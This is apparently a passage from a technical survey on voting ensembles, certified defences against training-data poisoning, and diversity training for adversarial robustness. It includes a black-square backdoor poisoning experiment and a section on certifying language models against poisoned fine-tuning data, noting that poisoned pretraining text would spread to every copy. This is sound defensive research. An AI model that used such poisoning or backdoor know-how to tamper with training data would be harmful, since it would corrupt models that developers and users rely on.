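Classifiers trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, and training them on separate samples from one source removes only part of the overlap. Their errors are more independent when they learn from different kinds of data or by different methods. Sharing data also matters when someone may have tampered with it. If nothing is known about how the classifiers respond to tampering, the result of a vote can be guaranteed only when each training example is used by few of them. The simplest way to ensure this is to train each classifier on a separate part of the data.

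### From new random seeds to new data sources

The earlier trials on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed that changing the random seed or architecture has little effect on which images a network fails on. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Horia Mania and colleagues compared published classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers agreed with each other far more often than their accuracies alone would imply.

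Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each classifier on a different random sample of the training data. Each sample is as large as the original set, but examples can be drawn more than once, so each sample leaves out about 37% of them. Any two classifiers still share about 63% of their distinct examples. Bagging works best for methods such as decision trees, which can change a lot when their data change a little. It can make ensembles of neural networks worse. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported in 2017 that their ensembles did worse with bagging than when they trained every network on all the data from different random starts.

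Reusing the same data to train many more classifiers adds little accuracy. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) trained 50 networks, each on a separate fiftieth of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the networks' vote was right on 70.15% of test images. Training 1,600 networks on overlapping samples of about the same size, with each image in 32 samples, raised this to 70.44%. On MNIST, going from 1,200 networks to 38,400 in the same way raised accuracy from 95.75% to 95.94%.

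In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Raphael Gontijo-Lopes, Yann Dauphin and Ekin Cubuk compared pairs of image classifiers that differed in random seed, training settings, architecture, training method or dataset. Pairs whose training differed more had less correlated errors and gained more accuracy when combined. Two models that were each right on about 76.5% of ImageNet test images reached 83.4% together.

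Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied a related question about automated decisions in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measured how often every system failed the same person and divided that rate by the one expected if the systems failed independently. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task.

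### Separate samples, similar mistakes

The most direct evidence on disjoint data comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a defence against tampering. Levine and Feizi divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into 1,200 parts of about 50 images and trained one network on each. The networks classified 77% of test images correctly on average, while their combined vote classified 95.85% correctly.

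That is a large improvement, but a vote of 1,200 independent networks of this quality would almost never be wrong, and the real vote was wrong on 415 of the 10,000 test images (4.15%). Differences between the digits can't easily explain this. If errors were independent within each digit, a vote this large would get nearly all images of a digit right or nearly all of them wrong. Its overall error would then be close to zero or a multiple of 10%, unless some digit produced a near tie. On these 415 images, networks that had no training images in common tended to choose the same wrong digit.

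Levine and Feizi found that even when the networks' training data were disjoint, the vote was more accurate if each network had its own random seed, because this made their outputs less correlated.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found a similar overlap in 2013, in one of the first studies of adversarial inputs (inputs changed slightly to fool a network). They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained small networks on each. They then altered images until one network misclassified all of them, and tested a network trained on the other half on the altered images. The second network misclassified about 5% to 8% of them, compared with 2% to 3% of images with random noise of similar size. With larger alterations, it misclassified between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size still caused less than 3% error.

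Networks trained on the same half of the data shared more of these failures. When two such networks had different layer sizes, the enlarged alterations made to fool one also fooled the other on 96% to 98% of the images. Training on separate data therefore reduced joint failures considerably, but far more remained than would occur by chance.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, offers an explanation. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. To test this, the researchers slightly altered CIFAR-10 images so that a network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes. To a person, nearly all of the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images labelled about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, so the faint patterns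 it learned must also help predict labels in ordinary images. Separate samples of photographs contain the same patterns, so networks trained on different samples can learn to rely on them.

Disjoint samples protect an ensemble against problems confined to one sample, such as a few mislabelled images, but not against problems found throughout the source. If the people who labelled the photographs regularly called vans "cars", every classifier would learn that mistake.

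### Smaller parts make weaker members

Dividing a fixed amount of data also leaves each member with less to learn from. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measured this effect on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. One network trained on all the data was right on 52.5% of test images. When the data was split into four parts, a typical member was right on 24.0% and the vote on 32.1%. With sixteen parts, the figures were 10.9% and 18.3%.

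They also narrowed the members to keep the total computation roughly constant, but this explains little of the loss. A single network of the width used for four parts still reached 50.7% when trained on all the data.

The loss in accuracy was smaller for an easier task. When a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among 100 guesses, an ensemble trained on sixteen parts of the data scored 83.2%, compared with 97.0% for one network. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest a rule of thumb for estimating how many parts a dataset can support, which is to divide its size by the number of examples one network needs for acceptable accuracy. A developer can estimate the number of examples needed by training a single network on a small fraction of the data, without building the ensemble.

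Splitting the training data among classifiers is mainly useful against data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts, alters or removes training examples to change a model's predictions. Splitting is usually not worthwhile if ordinary errors are the only concern.

### One poisoned example, one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation certifies answers against changes to the training data instead of changes to the input. Its perturbation set consists of every training set that differs from the current one by at most a stated number of insertions and deletions. The method has four steps:

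1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one example then never moves another to a different part.
2. Train one network on each part. Sort the examples and fix the random seed first, so that the same part always produces the same network.
3. Return the label with the most votes.
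4. Compute a certificate from the gap between the winner and the runner-up.

An inserted or deleted example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the answer survives any

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_a-n_b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. (The number is one lower if the gap is even and the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up.) Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered example may belong to a different part.

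Suppose 50 members vote on an image, with 35 for "car", 10 for "truck" and 5 for other classes. "Car" leads "truck" by 25 votes, so 12 poisoned examples cannot change the answer. After 12 changed votes, "car" still leads by 23 to 22, but a thirteenth could reverse the result.

If five members trained on each example, one poisoned example could change five votes and narrow the gap by ten. By this crude count, "car" would still be sure to win with two poisoned examples but not with three. If all 50 members trained on all the data, one poisoned example might change every vote, and counting votes would give no guarantee. Ordinary bagging is nearly as bad, since about 32 of the 50 members train on each example.

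Nobody has to know whether the training data are clean, because even if an attacker has already poisoned 12 examples, the clean data would have produced the same label.

That label may still be wrong. If the image shows a truck, the label "car" is still certified against 12 poisoned examples, and the clean data would also have produced "car". Levine and Feizi report only correct certified answers, so their results don't show how often a certified label is wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 separate parts, the vote was correct and certified against ten poisoned examples on 46.44% of test images, and it was wrong on 29.85%. A system that answered only with such a certificate could therefore be wrong on 0% to 39% of its answers, depending on how many of the wrong votes were also certified.

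### More parts, larger but fewer certificates

With $k$ parts, no answer can be certified against more than $k/2$ poisoned examples. Adding parts raises this limit but makes each classifier less accurate, so the votes are more divided. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results, including results on a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column is the number of poisoned examples at which half of the test images still have a correct certified answer.

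| Collection | Parts | Average member right | Vote right | Half certified at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | never |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

MNIST is easy enough that networks trained on about 20 images each still form a useful vote. On the other two datasets, splitting the training data into more parts reduced both accuracy and the typical certificate. For traffic signs, doubling the number of parts more than doubled the vote's errors. The vote never abstained, because a plurality vote always returns a label.

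More parts can still be better against a large attack. On CIFAR-10, 250 parts gave slightly lower certified accuracy than 50 against ten poisoned examples, but much higher certified accuracy against twenty.

These certificates are based on the worst case for every member, and real attacks often need many more poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi placed a black square on some training images and relabelled them to make networks associate the square with one class. Voting reduced the attack's success even when there were far more poisoned images than parts. They found that this kind of attack is less effective on a small training set than on a large one with the same percentage of poisoned images. Splitting the data leaves each network with too few poisoned images to learn the association reliably. This finding covers only particular attacks, and others might not have the same weakness.

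### Overlapping parts and a second round of voting

Finite Aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi tested with 1,600 networks, gets larger certificates by letting the classifiers' training sets overlap in a planned way. It splits the data into $kd$ small buckets and uses each bucket to train $d$ of the $kd$ classifiers, so each classifier still trains on about $1/k$ of the data.

The crude count assumes that every member an example reaches had voted for the winner. But the system knows which members each bucket reaches and how they voted. A member that already votes for the runner-up can't help the attacker any further, and one that votes for a third class narrows the gap by only one vote. If a bucket reaches $d$ members, of which $a$ vote for the winner and $b$ for the runner-up, poisoning it narrows the gap by at most

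$$2a+(d-a-b)=d+a-b$$

votes. To certify an answer against $r$ poisoned examples, Wang and colleagues add up the $r$ largest of these numbers and check that the total doesn't close the gap. They repeat this for every rival class.

In the example with 50 members and five members per bucket, suppose half the buckets each reach four "car" voters and one "truck" voter. The other half each reach three "car" voters, one "truck" voter and one member that votes for something else. A poisoned example does the most damage in the first kind of bucket, where it can narrow the gap by $5+4-1=8$ votes. Three poisoned examples can therefore reduce the 25-vote gap by at most 24, so they cannot change the answer. The crude count guarantees this for only two.

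This is still far below the 12 for disjoint parts, but each of those members had only a fiftieth of the data, while each of these has a tenth. The fair comparison is with ten disjoint parts, which also give each member a tenth. If seven of those ten members voted for "car", two for "truck" and one for something else, two poisoned examples could not change the answer. Overlap therefore lets the ensemble tolerate one more poisoned example here, but it requires training five times as many networks.

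*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how an ensemble votes without changing how its members are trained. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, in which every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Members that had voted for other classes now count too, and they often widen the winner's lead. In one example with seven networks, a single poisoned sample could turn a plurality for "cat" into one for "dog", but with a run-off the attacker would need at least two.

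The certificate is harder to compute because an attacker has more ways to change the prediction. Poisoned examples could help the runner-up win the second round, push the original winner out of the first, or replace the runner-up with a third class that would do better against the winner. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples each route needs and use the smallest.

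They also tested an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train 16 networks with different seeds on each part, average their scores, and give each part only one vote. One poisoned example can still change only one vote, and each vote depends less on luck in training. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of poisoned examples. In the first column, "1/50" means each network trains on about a fiftieth of the data.

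| Data per network | Method | Networks | 10 poisoned | 20 poisoned | 40 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Disjoint parts | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0 |
| | Disjoint, run-off | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% | 0 |
| | Overlapping parts | 800 | 48.9% | 19.9% | 0 |
| | Disjoint, 16 seeds per part | 800 | 50.9% | 26.0% | 0 |
| 1/250 | Disjoint parts | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 19.0% |
| | Disjoint, run-off | 250 | 46.1% | 37.9% | 23.2% |
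| | Overlapping parts | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 22.0% |
| | Disjoint, 16 seeds per part | 4,000 | 45.5% | 36.4% | 21.9% |
| | Overlapping, run-off | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 26.4% |

The run-off matched or beat overlapping parts in most comparisons with a sixteenth as many networks. Training on the smaller parts took about 3 hours, compared with 47 hours for the overlapping version. Extra seeds helped most when each network had more data.

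Random sampling can also provide certificates if each sample is small enough that any one example is used to train only a few classifiers. These certificates hold only with a stated confidence, and they were weaker in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, the published random methods certified fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against ten poisoned examples and fewer than 25% against twenty.

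### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better voting rules have added only a few percentage points, and there may be a limit to what any defence can achieve. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that with $N$ training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones, where $n$ is the smallest number of clean examples from which the best learning method can classify a given input reliably. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn and the training set has 50,000, the limit would be of the order of 50.

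Intuitively, if $n$ examples are just enough to learn from and about one example in every $n$ is poisoned, a sample of that size will usually contain some poison. If the conjecture holds, splitting the data is close to the best possible defence, because parts of size $n$ give $N/n$ fairly reliable classifiers, and the winning class leads by a fixed share of the $N/n$ votes.

Two of the proofs concern tasks that amount to memorisation. In one, each of $k$ classes has a single typical input, and the learner must learn which label belongs to each input. This takes about $k$ examples, and an attacker can defeat any method by changing about $N/k$ examples. In the other, $m$ unrelated inputs each have their own label, and the same holds with $m$ in place of $k$.

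Wang and colleagues also studied classes whose examples form round, normally distributed clouds. They proved a lower limit on the number of clean examples a learner needs, and showed that an attacker can succeed by poisoning a share of the data equal to one divided by that limit. This fits the conjecture. But a learner might need many more examples than the lower limit, in which case $N/n$ would be smaller than the number of poisoned examples in the proof.

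A simple calculation suggests that this gap matters when labels are noisy. Suppose all training examples have the same input, with 51% labeled 1 and the rest 0. A majority of 2,500 examples gives the more common label about 84% of the time, so we can set $n$ to 2,500, which makes $N/n$ equal to 400 for a million examples. The full set has about 20,000 more 1s than 0s, so a plain count of all the labels still gives 1 after nearly 20,000 inserted examples. Splitting the data into 400 parts would give about 336 votes to 64, and that majority survives only about 136 insertions. The difference grows without limit as the labels get noisier, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture may hold for tasks where a few clean examples settle the answer, but it seems too pessimistic for tasks that require adding up many weak clues.

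Its practical advice has still worked well. If members can learn from less data, the same dataset can be split into more parts. Wang and colleagues trained the members on automatically varied copies of the images, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

The conjecture concerns an attacker targeting a single input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the effect of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because one poisoned dataset may be unable to affect every test input. For example, in Finite Aggregation's baseline of 50 disjoint CIFAR-10 parts, 67.85% of images had a correct certified answer against one poisoned example, but no single poisoned example could have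 lowered the vote's accuracy on the whole test set below 68.79%.

### When one changed label isn't enough to change a vote

Counting votes assumes that one poisoned example could change a member's vote to any class. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), drops this assumption for attackers who can change only labels. For each member, their method calculates how many labels in its part of the training data an attacker would have to change to move its vote to each class. It then finds the fewest label changes that would change the ensemble's result.

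In the example with 35 votes to 10, suppose each member's vote doesn't change until three labels in its own part are changed. The attacker still has to change 13 votes, but must now change three labels for each, so the answer stays the same for up to 38 changed labels instead of 12.

With this more exact count, fewer parts were often better. Among correctly classified images, CIFAR-10 predictions withstood a median of 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Both comparisons used training settings that strongly limit how much a network fits individual examples. With much weaker limits, adding parts raised the median.

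Single models trained on all the data did even better. In telling 1s from 7s, a single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size that reduced the best ensemble's to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single model still had some correct certified answers after 1,000 labels were changed, or 2% of the training set. The reason can be seen in one of the model types. With strong enough limits on fitting, its prediction is a weighted vote of all the training labels, in which the labels of similar images count for more. Splitting that vote into many smaller votes loses part of the margin, as in the calculation with noisy labels.

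Classifiers that share all their training data can therefore still have a guarantee, if a certifier can analyse the training itself. So far this is possible only under narrow conditions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained their main results for networks with infinitely wide layers, which only approximate real networks. They also assumed that the training images themselves were unaltered.

### Members built on one pretrained model

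Splitting the data into small parts reduces members' accuracy less if they don't have to learn everything from their own part. In a second version of Levine and Feizi's method, which also guards only against changed labels, all members share features learned from the whole set of images without labels. Each member then learns to classify from the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the average member classified 89.1% of images correctly, compared with 56.4% without shared features.

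The shared features also seem to have caused shared mistakes. The vote was right on 90.9% of images, less than two points better than the average member. With 1,000 parts, the average member was right on only 75.8%, but the vote was still right on 89.0%. The vote was wrong on roughly one image in ten no matter how the researchers divided the labels, perhaps because the features made those images look like members of another class.

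The guarantee is valid because an attacker who changes only labels can't affect the features. An attacker who could also add images might change the features and therefore every vote.

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) made 500 copies of a pretrained model with about a billion parameters and trained each copy on a different 100 examples of how to call software tools. The copies' combined vote chose the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the original model. In the median test, an attacker would have had to poison 249 of the 50,000 examples to induce a different valid tool call, close to the maximum possible of about 250. The copies must have been almost unanimous in such cases, which isn't surprising because they all started from the same model.

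They also split a dataset of human preferences between responses into 20 parts and trained three pretrained models on them. If an attacker poisoned five examples, the first word or word fragment of the response was certain to stay the same on 45% to 70% of prompts with a plain vote, depending on the model, and on 91% to 96% with a run-off. The run-off probably helped so much because a language model chooses from tens of thousands of possible words and fragments, and many first-round votes therefore go to neither of the top two.

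None of these certificates covers the pretrained model. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee for preference training covers only changes to the preference data. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining text, all 20 or all 500 copies would inherit the effect, and a unanimous vote would not be evidence against poisoning. To extend the voting guarantee to that text, developers would have to pretrain a separate model on each part of it. This would cost far more than adapting copies of one model, and each model would again have less data.

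## Can classifiers be trained or chosen to fail on different inputs?

To some extent, researchers can train or choose networks so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the others, and some ensembles built this way have higher certified accuracy. In the most detailed experiment, however, each network showed most of the gain on its own, so the training had mainly made the networks steadier. These methods also target images that the networks label correctly, while a certified error begins with an image that they label wrongly. None of the studies below counted certified errors directly.

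### Early methods aimed at transfer

An image altered to fool one network often fools another, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found it even between networks with no training images in common. Researchers first tried to diversify networks against attack by reducing transfer. They measured accuracy under attack but did not compute certificates.

Tianyu Pang and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). ADP lets an ensemble's networks agree on the most likely class but rewards them for scoring the other classes differently. For an image of a 4, one network's second choice might be 9 and another's 7. A change to the image that switches the first network's answer from 4 to 9 is then less likely to switch the second's to 9 too.

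Faint patterns in images help networks classify them but also make the networks easy to fool. *DVERGE* (2020) finds patterns that mislead one network and trains the others to resist them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker with full access to the networks can change each pixel by up to 0.02.

| Training | Networks | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.8% | 0.4% |
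| | 8 | 93.4% | 4.9% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3% | 10.2% |
| | 8 | 91.1% | 26.3% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 3 | 81.4% | 59.1% |

Adding networks helped, but training on attacked images helped much more, at a cost of about ten points of ordinary accuracy.

Even ADP's 4.9% is probably too high. When the attacker instead altered images to fool a different model and transferred them, the eight ADP networks were right on only 0.4%. An attacker who can see inside the networks should do at least as well as one who can't. The direct attack had probably missed many harmful changes because the networks' gradients misled it. (A gradient lists how fast a score changes as each pixel changes, and most attacks follow it.)

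*TRS* (2021) trained classifiers to have gradients that point in different directions and scores that change smoothly. In its experiments, ADP's accuracy fell sharply when attacks ran for more steps, but the accuracy of DVERGE and TRS did not. TRS also kept over 85% accuracy on MNIST against a large transferred attack that reduced DVERGE to 20.2%.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) later reported less favourable results. It tested systems that pick one of three networks from the same method at random for each input. No network was robust on its own. An attack designed for such systems did better than a standard one against all three methods, and by a large margin against TRS and DVERGE. Low transfer can therefore coexist with members that are all easy to fool, though the test doesn't show how an average of the same networks would have done. According to an overview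 in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), some later methods added adversarial training against a range of public models, and one that tried to diversify networks by boosting their margins did no better than its predecessors.

### Why opposed gradients help

*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea of diverse gradients to derive a condition for certified robustness. The condition applies to ensembles that take a weighted average of their members' scores.

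Let $m_j$ be member $j$'s margin on an image, meaning the true class's score minus a rival's, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of that margin. Member $j$ has weight $w_j$. Assume that each member is smooth, so that the gradient of any class score changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If the ensemble labels the image correctly, no change shorter than $r$ can alter the label as long as, for every rival class,

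$$\Big\lVert \sum_j w_j g_j \Big\rVert_2 \le \frac{1}{r}\sum_j w_j m_j - \beta r \sum_j w_j.$$

Multiplying both sides by $r$ shows why. The most harmful change of length $r$ lowers the total margin by at most $r$ times the length of the summed gradient, plus an allowance for curvature that grows with $r^2$. The label stays the same if the total margin is large enough to cover this reduction. With a plus sign in front of $\beta$, the inequality becomes a necessary condition, so an ensemble that violates it can't be robust at that radius.

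The length of a sum of two vectors depends on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert\cos\theta.$$

Suppose two members each have a margin of 0.3 and a gradient of length 1, and their scores are linear, so $\beta$ is zero. Each member alone has a certified radius of 0.3. If both gradients are (1, 0), their average is also (1, 0), and the ensemble's certified radius is still 0.3. If one gradient is (1, 0) and the other is (−1, 0), their average is (0, 0), because any change that lowers one member's margin raises the other's by the same amount.

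| Angle between gradients | Length of average gradient | Certified radius of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.30 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 180° | 0 | unlimited |

RobBoost, the weighting method described earlier, uses the same gradient cancellation among existing networks. In real networks, curvature keeps the radius finite even when the gradients cancel completely.

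Yang and colleagues go slightly too far in describing diverse gradients and large margins as necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble. The inequality concerns only the length of the summed gradient, so identical members with short gradients satisfy it just as well as different members with long ones. In the example, halving both gradients has the same effect as turning them 120° apart.

The condition is also too crude to certify large changes. Ordinary networks are so uneven that $\beta$ is very large, and Yang and colleagues therefore consider scores averaged over random noise, for which $\beta$ is at most $2/\sigma^2$. With this bound, the sufficient condition never holds beyond a radius of about $0.71\sigma$, because a margin can't exceed 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they report radii up to 2 with a $\sigma$ of at most 1, but those certificates come from Cohen and colleagues'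 sampling procedure. The theorem serves as a guide to training.

The proof does not require the label to be correct, so if the average score favours a wrong class, opposed gradients protect that wrong answer in the same way.

### Training for diversity and for margin

Yang and colleagues' diversity-regularised training takes networks already trained on noisy images and trains them together with two extra penalties. For each pair of networks, the gradient penalty $\lVert g_i+g_j\rVert_2$ favours gradients that cancel, and the margin penalty $-(m_i+m_j)$ favours confident correct answers, where $m_i$ is network $i$'s margin over its own runner-up class.

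Both penalties apply only to noisy copies that both networks label correctly. The training therefore does nothing directly about images that both get wrong.

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used three 110-layer networks with adversarial training. At a radius of 1.5, one ordinary network had a certified accuracy of 21.9%. Averaging three networks raised this by 2.3 points to 24.2%, and adding the diversity training raised it another 6.1 points to 30.3%.

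However, a single network from the specially trained ensemble reached 28.6%, and averaging it with the other two added only 1.7 points, slightly less than the gain from averaging ordinary networks. The gain should have been larger than for ordinary networks if the training had mainly taught the networks to fail on different inputs.

Yang and colleagues also tested each penalty separately, using networks without adversarial training, and compared them with ADP and GAL. GAL, which Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi introduced in 2019, penalises gradients for pointing in similar directions, regardless of their length. The figures are certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, each the best result for that radius across several training settings.

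| Training | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 78.9% | 13.6% |
| Noise only | 3 | 80.8% | 15.9% |
| GAL | 3 | 82.2% | 15.4% |
| ADP | 3 | 83.0% | 16.8% |
| Margin penalty | 3 | 81.1% | 17.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 3 | 81.0% | 20.2% |
| Both penalties | 3 | 81.5% | 24.9% |
| Both penalties | 1 of the 3 | 81.4% | 24.2% |

At radius 1.5, the gradient penalty alone added 4.3 points and the margin penalty alone added 1.3, while the two together added 9.0. Each penalty adds more when the other is already in use, so the combined gain can't be divided exactly between them. The gradient penalty adds 7.7 points instead of 4.3, and the margin penalty adds 4.7 instead of 1.3.

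Even the gradient penalty's share of the gain isn't all due to diversity, since a network can reduce the penalty by shortening its own gradient. GAL rewards only differences in direction, and it did no better than noise alone at radius 1.5. The comparison is rough because GAL uses the gradient of the training loss instead of the margin. Still, together with the strong result for a single member, it suggests that much of the penalty's gain came from shorter gradients.

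The gains at large radii can also come with much lower accuracy at small ones. The ensemble that reached 24.9% at radius 1.5 used noise with $\sigma$ = 0.5, and its certified accuracy at radius zero was 51.2%, compared with 69.4% for a plain average of three networks with the same noise. The share of images with a wrong answer or none therefore rose from 30.6% to 48.8%. Yang and colleagues don't report wrong answers and missing answers separately, so certified errors could have risen or fallen. The drop was smaller with adversarial training, where the ensemble that reached 30.3% at radius 1.5 had 56.4% at radius zero instead of 61.1%.

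The training helped less on ImageNet. For averages of three adversarially trained networks, it lowered certified accuracy from 55.2% to 49.8% at radius zero, made almost no difference at radius 1.5, and raised certified accuracy from 28.2% to 30.4% at radius 2.

ADP had the best result at radius zero on CIFAR-10, although it did little for large radii. The radius-zero result may matter more to a user who mainly wants fewer certified errors on unaltered images. Certified errors occur on at most 17.0% of these images with ADP and at most 19.2% with noise alone.

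### Giving members different jobs

A more direct way to make networks differ is to assign them different tasks, as Jonas and Evans did on MNIST. They trained each network with a table of penalties that set which confusions between digits mattered. A network trained to resist changes to even digits gave correct certified answers for 77.5% of even digits but only 38.0% of all digits. Averaging two specialists raised the overall figure to 78.1%, compared with 72.7% for one network trained to protect every digit.

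This training clearly gave the networks different weaknesses on altered images, but that does not show that they make different mistakes on unaltered ones. The earlier result that a unanimous vote of ten specialists was almost never wrong on unaltered images is better evidence on that point.

### Choosing members with a verifier

Amir and colleagues left the training alone and used their joint checks on pairs to choose among finished networks. The procedure had four steps:

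1. Train ten networks and find 200 images that all ten label correctly.
2. Put five of the networks in an ensemble. For every pair and every image, ask the verifier whether any change within a set limit makes both networks wrong.
3. Give each pair a mutual-error score, which is the share of images with such a joint mistake. A network's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual-error score with the other four.
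4. Replace a network that has a low uniqueness score with a spare that would score higher, and repeat until no replacement helps.

Each replacement reduces the total number of joint mistakes on the 200 images, so the procedure has to stop eventually. The improvement is guaranteed only on those images.

In the MNIST experiment, all 200 images showed a 0. Scoring one ensemble of five networks took 12,000 checks, which covered every image for ten pairs of networks at six limits between 0.01 and 0.06 per pixel. At a limit of 0.02, the second network shared 93 mistakes with its four partners in 800 checks, for a uniqueness score of 88.4%. The ninth network, a spare, would have shared 17 in its place and scored 97.9%. The second network was the most accurate of the five, so its overlap with the others would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy.

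Amir and colleagues then tested the ensembles on 200 random images of all digits. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images on which the verifier could prove that the average of the five networks stays correct. Replacing either of the two weakest members with the ninth network raised robust accuracy substantially. In a reverse experiment with the other five networks, swapping a member with a high uniqueness score for a lower-scoring one reduced robust accuracy. Ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original each time.

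On Fashion-MNIST, two successive replacements improved robust accuracy at every limit except one, an exception that Amir and colleagues attribute to checks that ran out of time. The scores came from pictures of coats. They were less general there and a poor guide to other clothing, so Amir and colleagues recommend using images from every class.

It is less clear that the method selects networks for being different. A network that is hard to fool shares few mistakes with any other network, so it gets a high uniqueness score even if the mistakes it does make are common ones. In the MNIST experiment, all five spares would have scored 94.4% to 97.9% in the second network's place, while the original five scored 88.4% to 92.1%. The spares may simply have been more robust. Comparing the number of mistakes each pair shares with the number expected from the two networks' individual error rates would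 help show whether they were also more different.

The selection also left out the images most relevant to certified errors, those on which all the networks agree on a wrong label. Amir and colleagues discarded these images and used only ones that all ten networks labelled correctly. On MNIST, the discarded images made up about 0.3% of those on which the networks agreed. To reduce certified errors, the procedure could start from the discarded images and look for a spare that labels them differently.

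### Better networks or more different ones?

The strongest case against pursuing diversity for its own sake comes from ordinary accuracy. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, start from an identity for ensembles that average their members' probabilities:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{diversity}.$$

Loss is a penalty for giving the true class a low probability, and diversity is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Making the members more different helps only if it raises diversity by more than it raises the members' own loss.

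Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks, using four methods of encouraging or discouraging diversity. Encouraging diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 ensembles and made no clear difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks classified 71.49% of images correctly with ordinary training, 71.10% with moderate encouragement and 70.16% with strong encouragement. Discouraging diversity either improved accuracy or did not harm it in 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks.

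Their explanation is that the training can't be targeted at the test images the networks will get wrong, so it makes the networks disagree more on all images. Large networks give the true class a probability near 100% on most images, so they can differ there only if at least one lowers that probability. Small networks make more low-confidence predictions, where disagreement can help. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) accepts this explanation but notes that an ensemble can't beat its best member unless the members sometimes disagree.

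Voting also has less potential to reduce errors in large networks. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) proved in *When are ensembles really effective?* that the share of errors a majority vote removes can't exceed the members' rate of disagreement divided by their average error rate. If networks are wrong on 5% of inputs and two of them disagree on 2%, voting can remove at most 40% of the errors, leaving an error rate of at least 3%. This ratio was usually much lower for networks that fit their training data perfectly. It was below one for 25 copies of the language model BERT on all seven tasks tested. Random forests kept a high ratio, which helps explain why voting works so well for decision trees.

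Differences between classifiers can still help. Abe and colleagues also built 1,477 ensembles, each combining four networks with different designs but similar performance. At the same level of member performance, these mixed ensembles generally did better than ensembles of four networks with one design. The earlier comparison of ImageNet models that differed in their training also suggests that differences help. Amir and colleagues' replacements add some evidence for robust accuracy, because their networks were almost equally accurate to begin with.

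The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much accuracy individual classifiers lose when they are made to differ. Diversity helps when they lose none, but Abe and colleagues found that choosing stronger networks helped far more than mixing designs, even though stronger networks gave more similar answers. The best ensembles in their collection had very little diversity.

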